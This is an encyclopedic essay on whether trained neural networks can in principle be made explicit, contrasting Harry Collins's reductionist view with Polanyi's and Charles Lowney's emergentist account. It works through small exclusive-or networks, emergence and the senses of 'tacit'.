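# Are neural networks explicable in principle or irreducibly tacit?

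## What the dispute is about

Neural networks, also called connectionist networks, are computing systems made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Their builders train them on examples instead of writing rules for the task. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Speech recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks.

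Nobody writes the rules by which a trained neural network works, and people disagree about whether anybody could. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks people can in principle make explicit whatever such a network does, because it is a chain of physical causes in a computer. The philosopher Charles Lowney disagrees. Following Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), the scientist and philosopher who coined the term "tacit knowledge", he holds that a trained network has a structure that no account of its lower-level causes captures. The two debated this in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), where Lowney reviewed Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* and Collins replied. Lowney has since restated his position in light of language models in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026). In 1989, the philosopher Martin Davies had asked a different question about networks, namely whether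 the causes inside one have the same organisation as the rules people ascribe to it.

These writers mean different things by "tacit", "explicit" and "irreducible". The differences are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

### How a connectionist network works

Every unit in a network holds a number, its activation. Input units take theirs from outside, for instance from the brightness of a pixel. Output units carry the answer. Between them lie hidden units, and most of the dispute is about these. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, all the units do much the same small sum. A unit multiplies the activation of each sender by the weight on the connection from it, adds up the products, and passes the total through an activation function:

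activation = f(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an)

Here a1 to an are the senders' activations, w1 to wn are the weights, and f is a simple function, such as one that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 or one that gives 0 unless the total passes a threshold. A negative weight makes the sender inhibit the receiver. Because the units are so alike, whether a network pronounces English or sorts photographs depends almost entirely on its wiring and weights.

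Training sets the weights by correcting errors. For example, an output unit might have no threshold and two inputs, both at 1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1. It outputs 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.5. A simple correction rule adds to each weight one tenth of the error times the input on that connection, which is 0.05 here. The weights are now 0.45 and 0.15, and the output is 0.6. A second pass brings the output to 0.68, and further passes bring it closer to 1.

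Hidden units need something cleverer, because the training examples contain no right answer for them. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards from the output. It computes how much a tiny change in each weight would change the total error E, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling male from female faces. The weights start at random values, the training set contains pictures with the right answer attached, and a typical run takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment. If it goes well, the network also sorts faces that were not in the training set. The designer chose how many hidden units there would be. What each of them ended up doing came out of the training, and nobody chose that.

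A hidden unit also need not have a function that anyone could name. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to turn written English into a phonetic code for a speech synthesizer. Analysis of its hidden units showed that it had learned to distinguish consonants from vowels through two characteristic patterns of activity, each spread across all the hidden units, with no single unit for either category. In a distributed representation like this, a pattern over many units stands for something, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Someone can usually point to the line in an ordinary program that deals with vowels, but NETtalk has no such place, even though it encodes the distinction.

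### Two networks for one task

Exclusive-or is the logical function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, a network that computes it needs two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y.

A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR). It outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than some threshold t. For it to output 0 when both inputs are 0, t must be at least 0. For it to output 1 when just one input is on, w1 and w2 must each be greater than t. Then w1 + w2 is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. The network therefore needs hidden units. Two are enough, and there is more than one way to use them.

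- **Network A.** h1 is 1 if x1 + x2 > 0.5. h2 is 1 if x1 + x2 > 1.5. The output y is 1 if h1 − h2 > 0.5.
- **Network B.** h1 is 1 if x1 − x2 > 0.5. h2 is 1 if x2 − x1 > 0.5. The output y is 1 if h1 + h2 > 0.5.

A unit that fails its condition is 0. The four possible inputs then give:

| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
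| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks get every case right, but in different ways. When both inputs are on, the sum in Network A is 2, which passes both thresholds, so both hidden units turn on and cancel each other at the output. In Network B, the inputs cancel each other at the hidden units, so neither unit turns on. These weights are hand-picked, but training with smooth activation functions can produce either kind of arrangement, depending on the random initial weights.

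### Three questions about the same network

Anyone can write down the full state of networks A and B. Each has six weights and three thresholds. Network A's weights are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Network B's weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, with all three thresholds at 0.5. These nine numbers and a wiring diagram are a complete record of each network, enough to build an exact copy. A large language model may have many billions of weights, but they still fit in a finite file, which a company can copy from one machine to another. Collins starts from this fact to argue that a trained network can be written out, and Lowney does not dispute the fact.

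*Can anyone say what the parts do?* Someone could know all nine numbers without knowing what the parts do, though for these networks a minute's thought is enough to work it out. In Network A, h1 detects that at least one input is on, h2 detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when h1 is on and h2 is off. In Network B, h1 detects the first input without the second, h2 detects the second without the first, and the output unit turns on when either h1 or h2 is on. This is a mechanistic explanation, an account of what the parts do and how together they produce the behaviour. It can't be worked out from the final answers alone, because both networks give the same ones.

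The two networks respond differently when h2 is held at 0. Network A then outputs 1 whenever at least one input is on, while Network B outputs 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off. The claim about what h2 does in each network therefore has consequences that a sceptic can check.

It is less clear how far this method extends. Lowney says of hidden units in working networks that "their functions aren't directly accessible to programmers", and that the path from input to output is too tangled to decompose. NETtalk illustrates why. Even Network A has a trace of the problem, because no single hidden unit stands for "exactly one input is on". The pattern with h1 on and h2 off stands for it, and h1 is also on in the pattern for "both". But Collins's claim is about what is explicable in principle, and a programmer's inability to untangle a network today is weak evidence about that.

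*Does anyone learn something from the description "it computes exclusive-or" that they could not learn from the list of weights?* In one respect, plainly not. Given the nine numbers, anyone can run the four inputs and fill in the table, and the description is a short name for the result. Still, the name does some work that the numbers do not do by themselves. It picks out what A and B have in common with each other, and with endlessly many other settings of the weights. (Raise the output threshold of A from 0.5 to 0.7 and nothing in the table changes.)

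It also brings in a standard of failure. If the threshold of h2 in Network A is raised from 1.5 to 2.5, h2 never comes on, so the network answers 1 when both inputs are on. As a list of numbers, the new record is no worse than the old one, and only someone who wanted the network to compute exclusive-or can call it broken. The 0s and 1s also need interpreting. If 0 stands for true and 1 for false, at both the inputs and the output, the original Network A computes the opposite function, which is true when both statements are true or both are false.

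A reductionist can reply that the network's users supply both the standard of failure and the reading of the 0s and 1s, so an account of the network can be complete even though the weights contain neither. This seems right for the behaviour of the exclusive-or network. But to conclude from the weights that the network "computes exclusive-or", one needs an extra premise about what 0 and 1 stand for, which can't be derived from the nine numbers. Polanyi and Lowney put great emphasis on such premises when they argue that networks have irreducible structure.

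A true higher-level description can also omit facts about a network's behavior that are in the complete record. When x1 and x2 are both 0.4, the sum in Network A is 0.8, so h1 comes on, h2 stays off, and the output is 1. In Network B both differences are 0, so the output is 0. Exclusive-or is not defined for such in-between values, so nobody who knew only that both networks compute it could have predicted that their outputs would differ.

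### Two meanings of "tacit knowledge"

Polanyi's best-known sentence on tacit knowledge is "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can ride bicycles without being able to say how they keep their balance. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that its possessor cannot, or does not, put into words.

Collins uses "tacit" in a related sense but draws its boundary elsewhere. Polanyi defines tacit knowledge by how it functions. A cyclist relies on many bodily cues while attending to the road, and those cues stay tacit in use even if somebody later describes them. Polanyi treated cycling as an example of the tacit and, a few pages later, gave a formula for how a cyclist balances, without seeing any conflict. Lowney reports in the Polanyi Society exchange that Collins finds this ironic, because Collins counts a scientific explanation as one way of making a skill explicit. Strictly,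 Collins would reserve "tacit" for knowledge that cannot be made explicit, though he also allows the word for knowledge that has not yet been made explicit.

He adds that people should not speak of machines as having knowledge at all, since machines do not share human social life. So when the subject is a network, the question is whether people can explain how it does what it does. A network such as NETtalk cannot explain anything itself, but that does not distinguish it from a simple device such as a sieve.

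The other sense of "tacit" comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that speakers of a language know its grammar, although most of them could not state any of its deeper rules. On Davies's causal reading of this kind of knowledge, a system has tacit knowledge of a theory if its internal causal structure mirrors the structure of the theory, whether or not the system contains any statement of the rules. Lowney notes that Davies borrowed Chomsky's word "cognize" for this relation, partly to avoid the puzzle of how something tacit can be knowledge. Calling knowledge tacit in this sense does not imply that any of it is impossible to put into words.

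A network can be tacit in Davies's sense and in no way untellable. Consider two theories of exclusive-or. According to one, the answer is "true" when at least one statement is true and it is not the case that both are. According to the other, the answer is "true" when the first statement is true without the second, or the second without the first. The theories are logically equivalent. But Network A has a part for "at least one", a part for "both", and a connection by which "both" vetoes the answer, so its structure mirrors the first formulation. Network B has no part for "both", and its structure mirrors the second. On a rough application of Davies's idea, A tacitly knows one theory and B the other, and yet nothing about either network remains to be told. (Davies's test of whether a network follows a rule is more exacting than this.)

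The reverse can also happen. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs, most of them regular, in about 200 rounds of training, and did fairly well on verbs it had not met. While learning, it made mistakes like "broked", as children do. Now imagine a network whose answers for regular verbs all agree with the rule "add -ed", but which produces the ending for each verb through a different mixture of weights, with no common component. Imagine too that nobody has managed to say how it does this. People would call its skill tacit in Polanyi's sense, but in Davies's sense it would have no tacit knowledge of the rule, because no inner cause corresponds to the rule.

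Steven Pinker and Alan Prince suspected in 1988 that the actual network was something like that. They pointed out that it did badly on some new regular verbs, and took this as a sign that such networks are good at association and poor at mastering general rules. But their evidence was about outputs, and as Networks A and B show, outputs don't always reveal a network's inner structure.

### Reduction and emergence

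"Reducible" is also ambiguous. Ontological reduction is the claim that a higher-level thing is nothing over and above its parts, so the facts about the parts settle the facts about the whole. Explanatory reduction is the claim that an account purely in terms of the parts is enough to explain everything about the whole that needs explaining. Somebody can accept the ontological claim and reject the explanatory one.

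Networks A and B illustrate the gap. The weights, the wiring and the reading of 0 and 1 determine the table of answers. Someone might still ask why the two networks always agree on the four standard inputs. One answer is to trace all eight computations and observe that the outputs match. Another is to say that both networks compute exclusive-or. A reductionist will regard the eight traces as a complete explanation and the description "exclusive-or" as a convenience. An opponent will say that the traces prove that the networks agree but leave out what their agreement consists in. Further facts about the weights could not settle this disagreement, because both sides already have all of them.

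Those who think that wholes have properties of their own often speak of emergence, which has a weak and a strong sense. The weak sense that matters most here comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau. Baker, in *Emergence and Simulation*, cites his definition, which says that a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, describe this as prediction without compression, meaning that one has to go through every intermediate step to get the answer.

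The standard example is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. There are no other rules, yet in general the only way to find out whether a starting pattern will die out or grow for ever is to run the grid and watch.

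Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is an example. Bedau finds such cases mysterious and hard to characterise scientifically. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, also recognises a weak and a strong form but defines them in her own way. She holds that only the weak form is compatible with physicalism.

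Exclusive-or is not emergent in Bedau's sense, because there is a shortcut. Network A responds only to the sum of its inputs, and on the four standard inputs a sum of 1 gives the answer 1, while 0 and 2 give 0. A network with 100 on-off inputs has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs, too many for anyone to run. If it also has no shortcut, parts of its overall behaviour are weakly emergent. Collins could accept that and keep his position, since behaviour that can be derived only by simulation can still be derived. Lowney is right only if something about networks is strongly emergent or explanatory reduction fails for some reason other than length.

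Philosophers also disagree about whether weak emergence is a fact about the world. Bedau meant it as one, and in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* he argues that it has a kind of explanatory autonomy. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson and others have objected that a definition in terms of what cannot be derived describes only what somebody knows. Polanyi's view raises a similar question. Gulick (2026), in *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo Polanyianism*, quotes a remark of his to the effect that "our knowledge of" the emergent thing, rather than the thing itself, resists specification in terms of its lower-level particulars. Taken alone, the remark seems to deny only explanatory reduction. But Lowney reads Polanyi as tying the structure of tacit knowing to levels in what exists.

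### Who holds what

Collins takes the reductionist view that determinate physical causes fully account for what neural networks do, and that both their record and their workings can in principle be explained. He makes one large exception to explicability, for what he calls collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society and which he thinks nobody can foresee making explicit, but he thinks networks have none. Lowney agrees that computers cannot yet do what people do with collective tacit knowledge. He takes the emergentist view that an account of a network's lower-level causes leaves out its higher-level organisation, and he extends this view to much simpler machines, including sieves. He does not claim that networks or these simpler machines break any physical law.

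Polanyi is an awkward ally for him here. Bocharova (2014), in *The Emergence of Mind*, recalls that Polanyi classed neural models with computers and inference machines as formalised processes that cannot account for tacit knowing, though she finds later connectionism compatible with much of his philosophy. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, goes further and credits Polanyi with prefiguring neural networks. Davies does not have to take either side, because whether a network's causes mirror a given set of rules must be determined one network at a time. The answer could be yes for one network and no for another without Collins or Lowney having to change his mind.

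## Collins's argument that a trained network can be written out

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) starts with explicit knowledge. He thinks most writers on tacit knowledge wrongly start by asking what is special about skills that people cannot put into words, and assume that putting things into words is easy to understand. His argument about neural networks takes up only a few pages, but it depends on definitions that he develops over three chapters.

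### Strings and languages

Collins uses "string" to mean any physical thing with a pattern, such as ink on a page, sound waves in the air, marks left by the sea on a beach, or magnetised tape. Only something completely random or completely featureless is not a string. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his 2011 reply to reviewers, Collins explained that he had wanted a word so general that it meant almost nothing, and that "thing" or "grom" might have been better choices. He was trying to avoid circularity, because words like "symbol" and "icon" already imply meaning, and anyone who uses them to explain how knowledge becomes explicit has assumed part of what needed explaining.

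A language, by contrast, is a set of meanings that belongs to a society. People use strings to share those meanings, but the strings do not contain them. On this view, Collins's own book contains no knowledge until someone who can interpret it reads it.

Collins distinguishes four ways in which a string can affect something. The string can physically hit the thing, as when people once treated a swelling on a tendon by striking it with the family Bible, whose words made no difference. It can leave a copy of its pattern. It can change what the thing does by mechanical means, as when a programmer loads new code into a computer. Finally, a person can interpret the string.

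A sergeant major's shout of "'Shun!" shows how mechanical effects differ from interpretation. New recruits hear the shout as an order to come to attention. If the sergeant major told them that today it meant "relax", they could probably comply. Thoroughly drilled soldiers respond almost by reflex and would find the change very hard. Collins thinks that computers are like the drilled soldiers and that only humans interpret.

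Collins has no theory of why a string suggests one meaning more readily than another. He says that the string "affords" the interpretation, and admits that he uses the word to cover a gap in his understanding.

### Four meanings of "explicable"

For Collins, explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on, at least partly, through strings. He identifies four things people mean when they call something explicable.

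| Sense | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | A longer string conveys a meaning that a shorter one did not | Two friends explain a remark that a bystander failed to follow |
| Transformation | Someone changes a string physically, so that it does more or people can read it | A machine deciphers a message to a U-boat |
| Mechanization | Someone builds a machine that reproduces what people do | A robot sprays chairs with a painter's movements |
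| Explanation | Scientists turn causes and effects into a written account | Polanyi's formula for balancing on a bicycle |

Collins says that he put this list together by hard labour and would be happier with a theory that made it obvious why there are four senses and not three or five. Something can be explicable in one sense but not in another. The bicycle formula explains how riders balance, but nobody can learn to ride from it. The robot sprays chairs although nobody has described the painter's movements in words. So calling a neural network explicable could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

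### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins then sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge is the weakest kind. People fail to pass it on because they are keeping a secret, or because they don't realise what the other person needs to know. Collins met a lot of it in the 1970s among scientists trying to build the TEA laser, which was then new. None of them succeeded from written sources alone. Still, with enough effort, somebody could write down any given piece of it.

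Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that knowledge of this kind is tacit for neither party, since one person has it explicitly and the other lacks it. That seems to hold for secrets, but it is less convincing for a craftsman who has never noticed what he does right.

Somatic tacit knowledge, the medium kind, is in people's bodies and brains, and the usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that scientists can in principle explain all such skills, even if the people who have them could never use the explanation. Sometimes people can't follow the written rules only because their bodies are too slow, and a suitable machine could follow them. In other cases, people can do the task only because of the materials their bodies are made of, and a machine made of something else will generally fail. He finds neither case mysterious, since a cat can't say how it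 hunts either, and nobody thinks its hunting calls for a special kind of knowledge.

Collective tacit knowledge is the strong kind, and a person can acquire it only by living in a society. One example is the rule against walking too close to other people in the street. What counts as too close varies with place and occasion, and nobody can list all the further rules that would settle it. Collins says we cannot foresee how to make this knowledge explicit in any of the four senses.

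Collins lists eight grades of that "cannot", from logical impossibility down to "I cannot tell you because it's a secret", and he does not claim to have discovered a law of nature. In 2011 he added that some genius might explain the social tomorrow. Others doubt that there is anything special to explain. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without assuming knowledge that belongs to a collective. Taber suggests that if people can detect the relevant cues, somebody could in principle write them down and program them into a machine.

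Most real skills mix the three kinds. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. In Lowney's summary, Collins holds that if a machine can do a task, the task is reducible. On this view, anything a network can do is explicable.

### The argument about neural networks

Collins leads up to neural networks with the example of a paint-spraying robot. A skilled worker guides the robot's arm around an intricate metal chair while a tape records the movements. The robot then plays the tape back to spray an identical chair without the worker. Nobody could understand the signals on the tape by looking at them, and they never pass through a human mind. The tape holds only one sequence of movements, which is useless for a chair of another shape. It doesn't hold what the worker knew about how much paint costs,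 how thick the coat should be and which surfaces matter, so the worker's tacit knowledge has not been transferred to it.

People train a neural network too, instead of programming it. Collins imagines one that learns to read words aloud. In what he calls a caricature of the process, a trainer types "cat", the network makes a random noise, and the trainer rewards any noise that is a little like the word. After enough rounds the network can speak. (Backpropagation is less haphazard, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference.) Collins suspects that such networks caused excitement because nobody could read their weights, just as nobody can read a brain. He thinks the excitement was a mistake, for reasons that one can set out in steps:

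1. Every string is accessible in principle, although the practical barriers may be almost insurmountable.
2. A trained network is a string, and the networks that people have built run on ordinary digital computers. The trained state therefore exists as 0s and 1s.
3. Anyone can copy those 0s and 1s without loss to another computer, which will then behave identically. Nobody can do this with a person's skill.
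4. If people can pass on an ability through an intermediary, such as a disk, then it is explicit.
5. So training a network makes something tacit explicit.
6. A network only transforms strings, and a thing that only transforms strings knows nothing, whether tacitly or explicitly.
7. So the network has not acquired tacit knowledge.

Collins does not state step 4 in his passage on networks. In his next chapter, he says that knowledge people can pass on through intermediaries is certainly explicit. The argument needs a premise like this to get from copying to explicitness.

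Collins supports steps 6 and 7, which do not depend on copying, with comparisons to sieves and dogs. A sieve sorts stones by size, usually better than a person can, but it would be odd to say that it knows how. He regards a dog's learning to fetch dead pheasants as conditioning, which physically alters the dog's brain. He thinks "tacit" makes sense only by contrast with "explicit", so he says that animals, which have no explicit knowledge, have no tacit knowledge either. On his account, a trained network does no more than Pavlov's dog did.

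The comparisons support the point that a thing can behave skilfully without knowing anything, but they are weaker as descriptions of networks. A sieve has no training, and the sprayer repeats one set of movements, whereas Collins allows that his network would learn to speak an indefinite number of words. The tape also records what the worker did, but a network's trainers supply only examples and corrections, so its weights are not a recording of anything they did.

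Step 3 is true of today's networks, with small qualifications. The second computer needs the right program to run the weights. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so an exact copy gives the same probabilities but not always the same sentences. Someone could also build a network from analogue parts, with continuous voltages for weights, whose copies would be approximate. Collins would not worry about this, because he thinks people can turn any analogue string into a digital one with enough work.

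Collins's contrast between networks and people is less secure. If every string is accessible in principle, then so is a cyclist's brain, and Collins thinks scientists could one day explain what it does. In that case, nobody can copy a cyclist's skill because of a practical limit, not because the cyclist has a kind of knowledge the network lacks. The difference in kind that Collins draws between people and machines concerns collective knowledge, and doesn't depend on how easily a file can be copied.

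### What copying a network establishes

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "accessible". Collins explains that a digital string is accessible because people can "comprehend and describe every element" of it and what that element does. People can describe what the letter A does in "cat", and a programmer can say exactly what would happen if one 0 in a long program became a 1. Tracking down such errors is part of debugging. His example of an inaccessible string is the *Mona Lisa*, because nobody can say which change to which bit of paint would make her smile better.

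Network A, which computes exclusive-or, passes this test. Suppose a computer stores h2's threshold of 1.5 in binary as 01.1. If the first digit flips to 1, the threshold becomes 3.5, which h2's input can never reach, and the network gets one answer wrong. If instead the last digit flips to 0, the threshold becomes 1, but h2 still comes on only when both inputs are on, so all four answers stay the same. Anyone can say what each digit does and why only the first error matters.

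With a large network, a programmer can still flip a digit, run the network and see what comes out, but this shows the effect on only one input at a time. To describe what the digit does, the programmer would need to know what difference it makes across the inputs the network might receive, and why. A perfect copy of the network does not help, because somebody who cannot read the original cannot read the copy either. In Collins's own example of ciphers, an eavesdropper could write down an enciphered U-boat message letter by letter and pass on a perfect copy, but neither the eavesdropper nor the recipient could read it without something like the machines at Bletchley Park.

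Collins might reply that it is enough to describe each weight's local effect, which is to multiply a number and pass the product on. But one can also describe the local effect of any fleck of paint on the *Mona Lisa*, which absorbs some colours and reflects others. Someone could scan the painting and copy the digital file without loss, and nobody would understand the smile any better. By this standard networks are accessible, but so is Collins's own example of something inaccessible. If the description must also cover what each element contributes to the whole performance, Collins needs evidence that people can give one for networks, and the fact that networks can be copied is not such evidence.

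Collins could fall back on step 1, the claim that every string is accessible in principle. If that is true, networks are accessible whether or not they run on digital computers. But he supports it by arguing that people could, with enough work, turn any string into a digital one, if necessary by going down to atoms or quantum states, which is again a way of making a complete record. This argument counts against the view that training adds something to a network that no file could hold, but it leaves open whether somebody could always understand the record.

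### Which sense of "explicable" a network meets

Step 5, that training makes something tacit explicit, is true if "explicable" means mechanization. A network that reads aloud uses causes and effects in a machine to reproduce something people do, whether or not anyone copies the network. Copying it also shows that the ability doesn't depend on one particular machine.

Even so, mechanizing a human skill does not by itself show how people perform it. Networks A and B give the same answers on the four standard inputs but compute them differently, so building B would not show how A works. Likewise, a network that reads aloud proves that some chain of causes can do the job, but not which chain does it in a person.

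The case for transformation is mixed, because running the network turns a typed word into sounds that people understand, but makes only the output readable. Collins gives a similar example of finding out what is on a CD by putting it into a computer. In his view, this makes nothing tacit explicit, because the computer has only changed one string into another. By the same reasoning, copying a file of weights does not seem to make anything tacit explicit either.

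Elaboration would require a longer string that conveys something to a reader. For Network A, the nine numbers and a remark that h2 detects "both" would be enough. A printout of several billion weights is long, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it. Explanation would require an account of how the causes inside the network produce its behaviour. The complete record is only the raw material for that account, as measurements are for a theory.

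*Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* recommends that anyone who calls knowledge explicit, explicable or tacit should say for whom and when, and that anyone who calls it explicit or explicable should also say in which of the four senses. This is good advice for networks. The skill of reading aloud is now explicable as mechanization for anyone who has the network's file and a computer to run it on. Unless researchers have already explained the same network, calling it explicable as explanation is a prediction that they will.

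### Does somebody have to interpret the machine?

Lowney raised a different objection in his 2011 review for the Polanyi Society. He accepts Collins's distinction between strings and language, and compares it to the logicians' distinction between syntax, which covers marks and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics, which covers what the marks mean. A machine can carry out every step of a proof by syntax alone, but the proof gives somebody knowledge only if the marks have a meaning and the assumptions are true. Lowney concludes that turning one string into another does not make explicit knowledge without an interpreter, so merely reading the marks in Collins's book aloud would not turn them into knowledge.

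Collins refuses to call a mechanical process "tacit knowledge" because he regards it as just the way the world unfolds. Lowney also argues that, by the same reasoning, Collins should refuse to call a purely mechanical process "explicit knowledge".

Collins had invited the charge that he equates string transformation with explicit knowledge. In the book he disagrees with Polanyi's remark that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable, and says he is thinking about exactly that: explicit knowledge without tacit knowledge, which he glosses as string transformation. In his reply, he called this a perhaps ill-advised joke and denied that he equates the two. He liked Lowney's observation that building a machine is just another string transformation, but said it missed a point he had neglected to put in the book. Building a machine makes something explicit, he argued, because nobody would build one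 unless they could use or interpret it. He promised to add the point to any second edition.

The reply brings Collins and Lowney closer, since it makes an interpreter part of what mechanization requires. Lowney agrees that a working model can make a bodily skill explicit, provided that people interpret it as a model of that skill. He likens the model to a proof.

But Collins writes "use/interpret" as though the two always went together. They do with a sieve, because whoever makes one understands that small stones fall through the holes and big ones don't, but they may not with a large neural network. People who use a network that reads aloud interpret the typed word and the sounds, and can tell when it has mispronounced something, without having to interpret any of the weights. Collins says that for him a thing has meaning if it is "interpretable in a usable way". The network's outputs easily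 meet this standard, but that doesn't make the weights any easier to interpret.

Collins's research on lasers gives a reason not to treat successful use as enough for explicit knowledge. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes him on the TEA laser, in which the inductance of a part called the top lead was important. Early builders did not necessarily know this, but by copying existing designs they ended up with suitably short leads and working lasers. Collins uses the case to illustrate how people can fail to know what they know. The builders could use their lasers and interpret what they did without the importance of the lead being explicit.

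An engineer who copies a file of weights is in a similar position, except that the laser builders needed personal contact with someone who had succeeded, while the engineer needs only the file. The network's ability is therefore explicit by Collins's test of transmission through an intermediary, and the laser builders' ability was not. But the engineer may understand why the network works no better than the builders understood the role of the lead. So Collins's reply to Lowney shows that the network's ability is explicable in the sense that it can be mechanized, but doesn't explain why the network works.

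### Whose knowledge becomes explicit?

Thornton objects that Collins describes processes, not anybody's knowledge of them. Thornton's main example is Polanyi's formula for cycling. To correct a tilt of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the side of the tilt, into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, so doubling the speed quadruples the required radius and doubling the tilt halves it. Nobody rides by working this out, but Collins remarked in a 2010 *New Scientist* article that a robot with faster reactions might, and concluded that this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all".

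Thornton finds this conclusion strange. A cyclist who cannot say how she balances still cannot say it after engineers build the robot, and she may never hear of the robot. He calls the supposed change in her knowledge a kind of "action at a distance".

Collins makes the same point about typing. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without looking, a beginner has to search for them, and a machine could scan a page and retype it. One might say that the typist has tacit knowledge, the beginner has explicit knowledge and the machine has none. Collins observes that skilled typists slow down when they think about the rules, but he treats this as a fact about humans that has no bearing on knowledge itself. Thornton objects that if we ignore how people grasp a task, only the task is left.

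Thornton traces the trouble to Collins's decision to start from strings instead of words. Almost everything is a string, and Collins treats causes and effects as string transformations. If transforming a string makes something explicit, it is hard to see what could remain tacit. Thornton suspects that Collins avoided words because he took from Wittgenstein the lesson that no rule contains all the rules for applying it. The series "2, 4, 6, 8" can go on with "10, 12" or with "who do we appreciate?", and Collins concluded that something tacit must bridge the gap between what people say and what they mean. Thornton denies that there is a gap. To drivers who live with stop signs, for example, the sign simply means "stop". By this standard, the words a chatbot receives and produces are signs, but its individual weights are not, because no community uses them to say anything.

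Collins published an article, *Refining the Tacit* (2013), in the same journal issue as Thornton's, and in its opening he named Wittgenstein's later philosophy as a dominant model for his work. Collins's earlier work already contains the materials for an answer to Thornton. In 2011, he admitted that something was "not quite squared-away" in his position, because he treats knowledge as stuff that people pass around and also says that only humans know anything. But the book contains a way to ease the tension. He says there that a scientific account of what animals do makes it explicable for us and not for the animals, and that the people who have a bodily skill need not be the ones who explain it.

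So Collins could say that balancing stays tacit for the cyclist but is explicable for the engineer. "Less tacit" would then mean only that there are fewer obstacles to somebody explaining the skill. This seems to meet the objection about action at a distance. He would have to give up the single scale on which the robot's success makes the cyclist's own knowledge less tacit, but little else in his scheme depends on it.

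Thornton's complaint does not undermine an account of the process inside a network, since Collins denies that networks have any knowledge for the account to leave out. It is more awkward for Collins's claim that training makes "something tacit" explicit, because tacit knowledge has to belong to somebody. In the paint sprayer example, it belonged to the worker who guided the arm. The network that reads aloud might seem to make human readers' tacit knowledge explicit, but it may not work as they do. And if engineers train a network to do something that no person can do, there is nobody whose tacit knowledge the training could have made explicit. Collins could then claim only that somebody could explain the mechanism, which a copy of the weights does not show.

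## Polanyi's and Lowney's argument that networks have irreducible structure

Whereas Collins asks what people can pass on and in what form, Polanyi asked what people do when they come to know something. He thought the answer limited how much of any skill anyone could spell out. He also argued that machines have a structure that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Lowney combines these two ideas in his argument about neural networks.

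### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, takes perception as his model. When people move a hand about in front of their eyes, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, but they see a single unchanging hand because they rely on many clues in the field of vision, the eye muscles and the inner ear. Polanyi illustrates the effect of some of these clues with a finger viewed through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. The finger seems to swell as it moves closer, because the sheet hides the surroundings that normally help keep its apparent size constant.

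In Polanyi's terms, people attend *from* clues, of which they have a subsidiary awareness, *to* an object, of which they have a focal awareness. He calls this act of integration tacit knowing, and finds it in bodily skills, recognising faces, understanding language and scientific discovery. For example, someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick at first notices jerks against their palm. With practice, they feel the tip of the stick touching things and no longer notice the jerks.

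Polanyi found support in an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not say which ones they were. This is good evidence that people can learn a connection without being able to report it, but not that nobody can report it, since the experimenters had the list of syllables.

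Polanyi bases his argument for a deeper limit on what happens when people turn their attention back to the clues. If they repeat a word several times while listening closely to its sound, it loses its meaning. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can paralyse their own movements. Polanyi concludes that nobody can look at a thing and attend from it to its meaning at the same time.

In his 2011 review of Collins, Lowney drew three conclusions. People cannot observe the act of attending from clues to a whole, because observing it makes it another object of attention. They can describe a clue only indirectly, because isolating a clue changes how it works. They will always miss some clues, because they don't know what to look for until they have grasped the whole.

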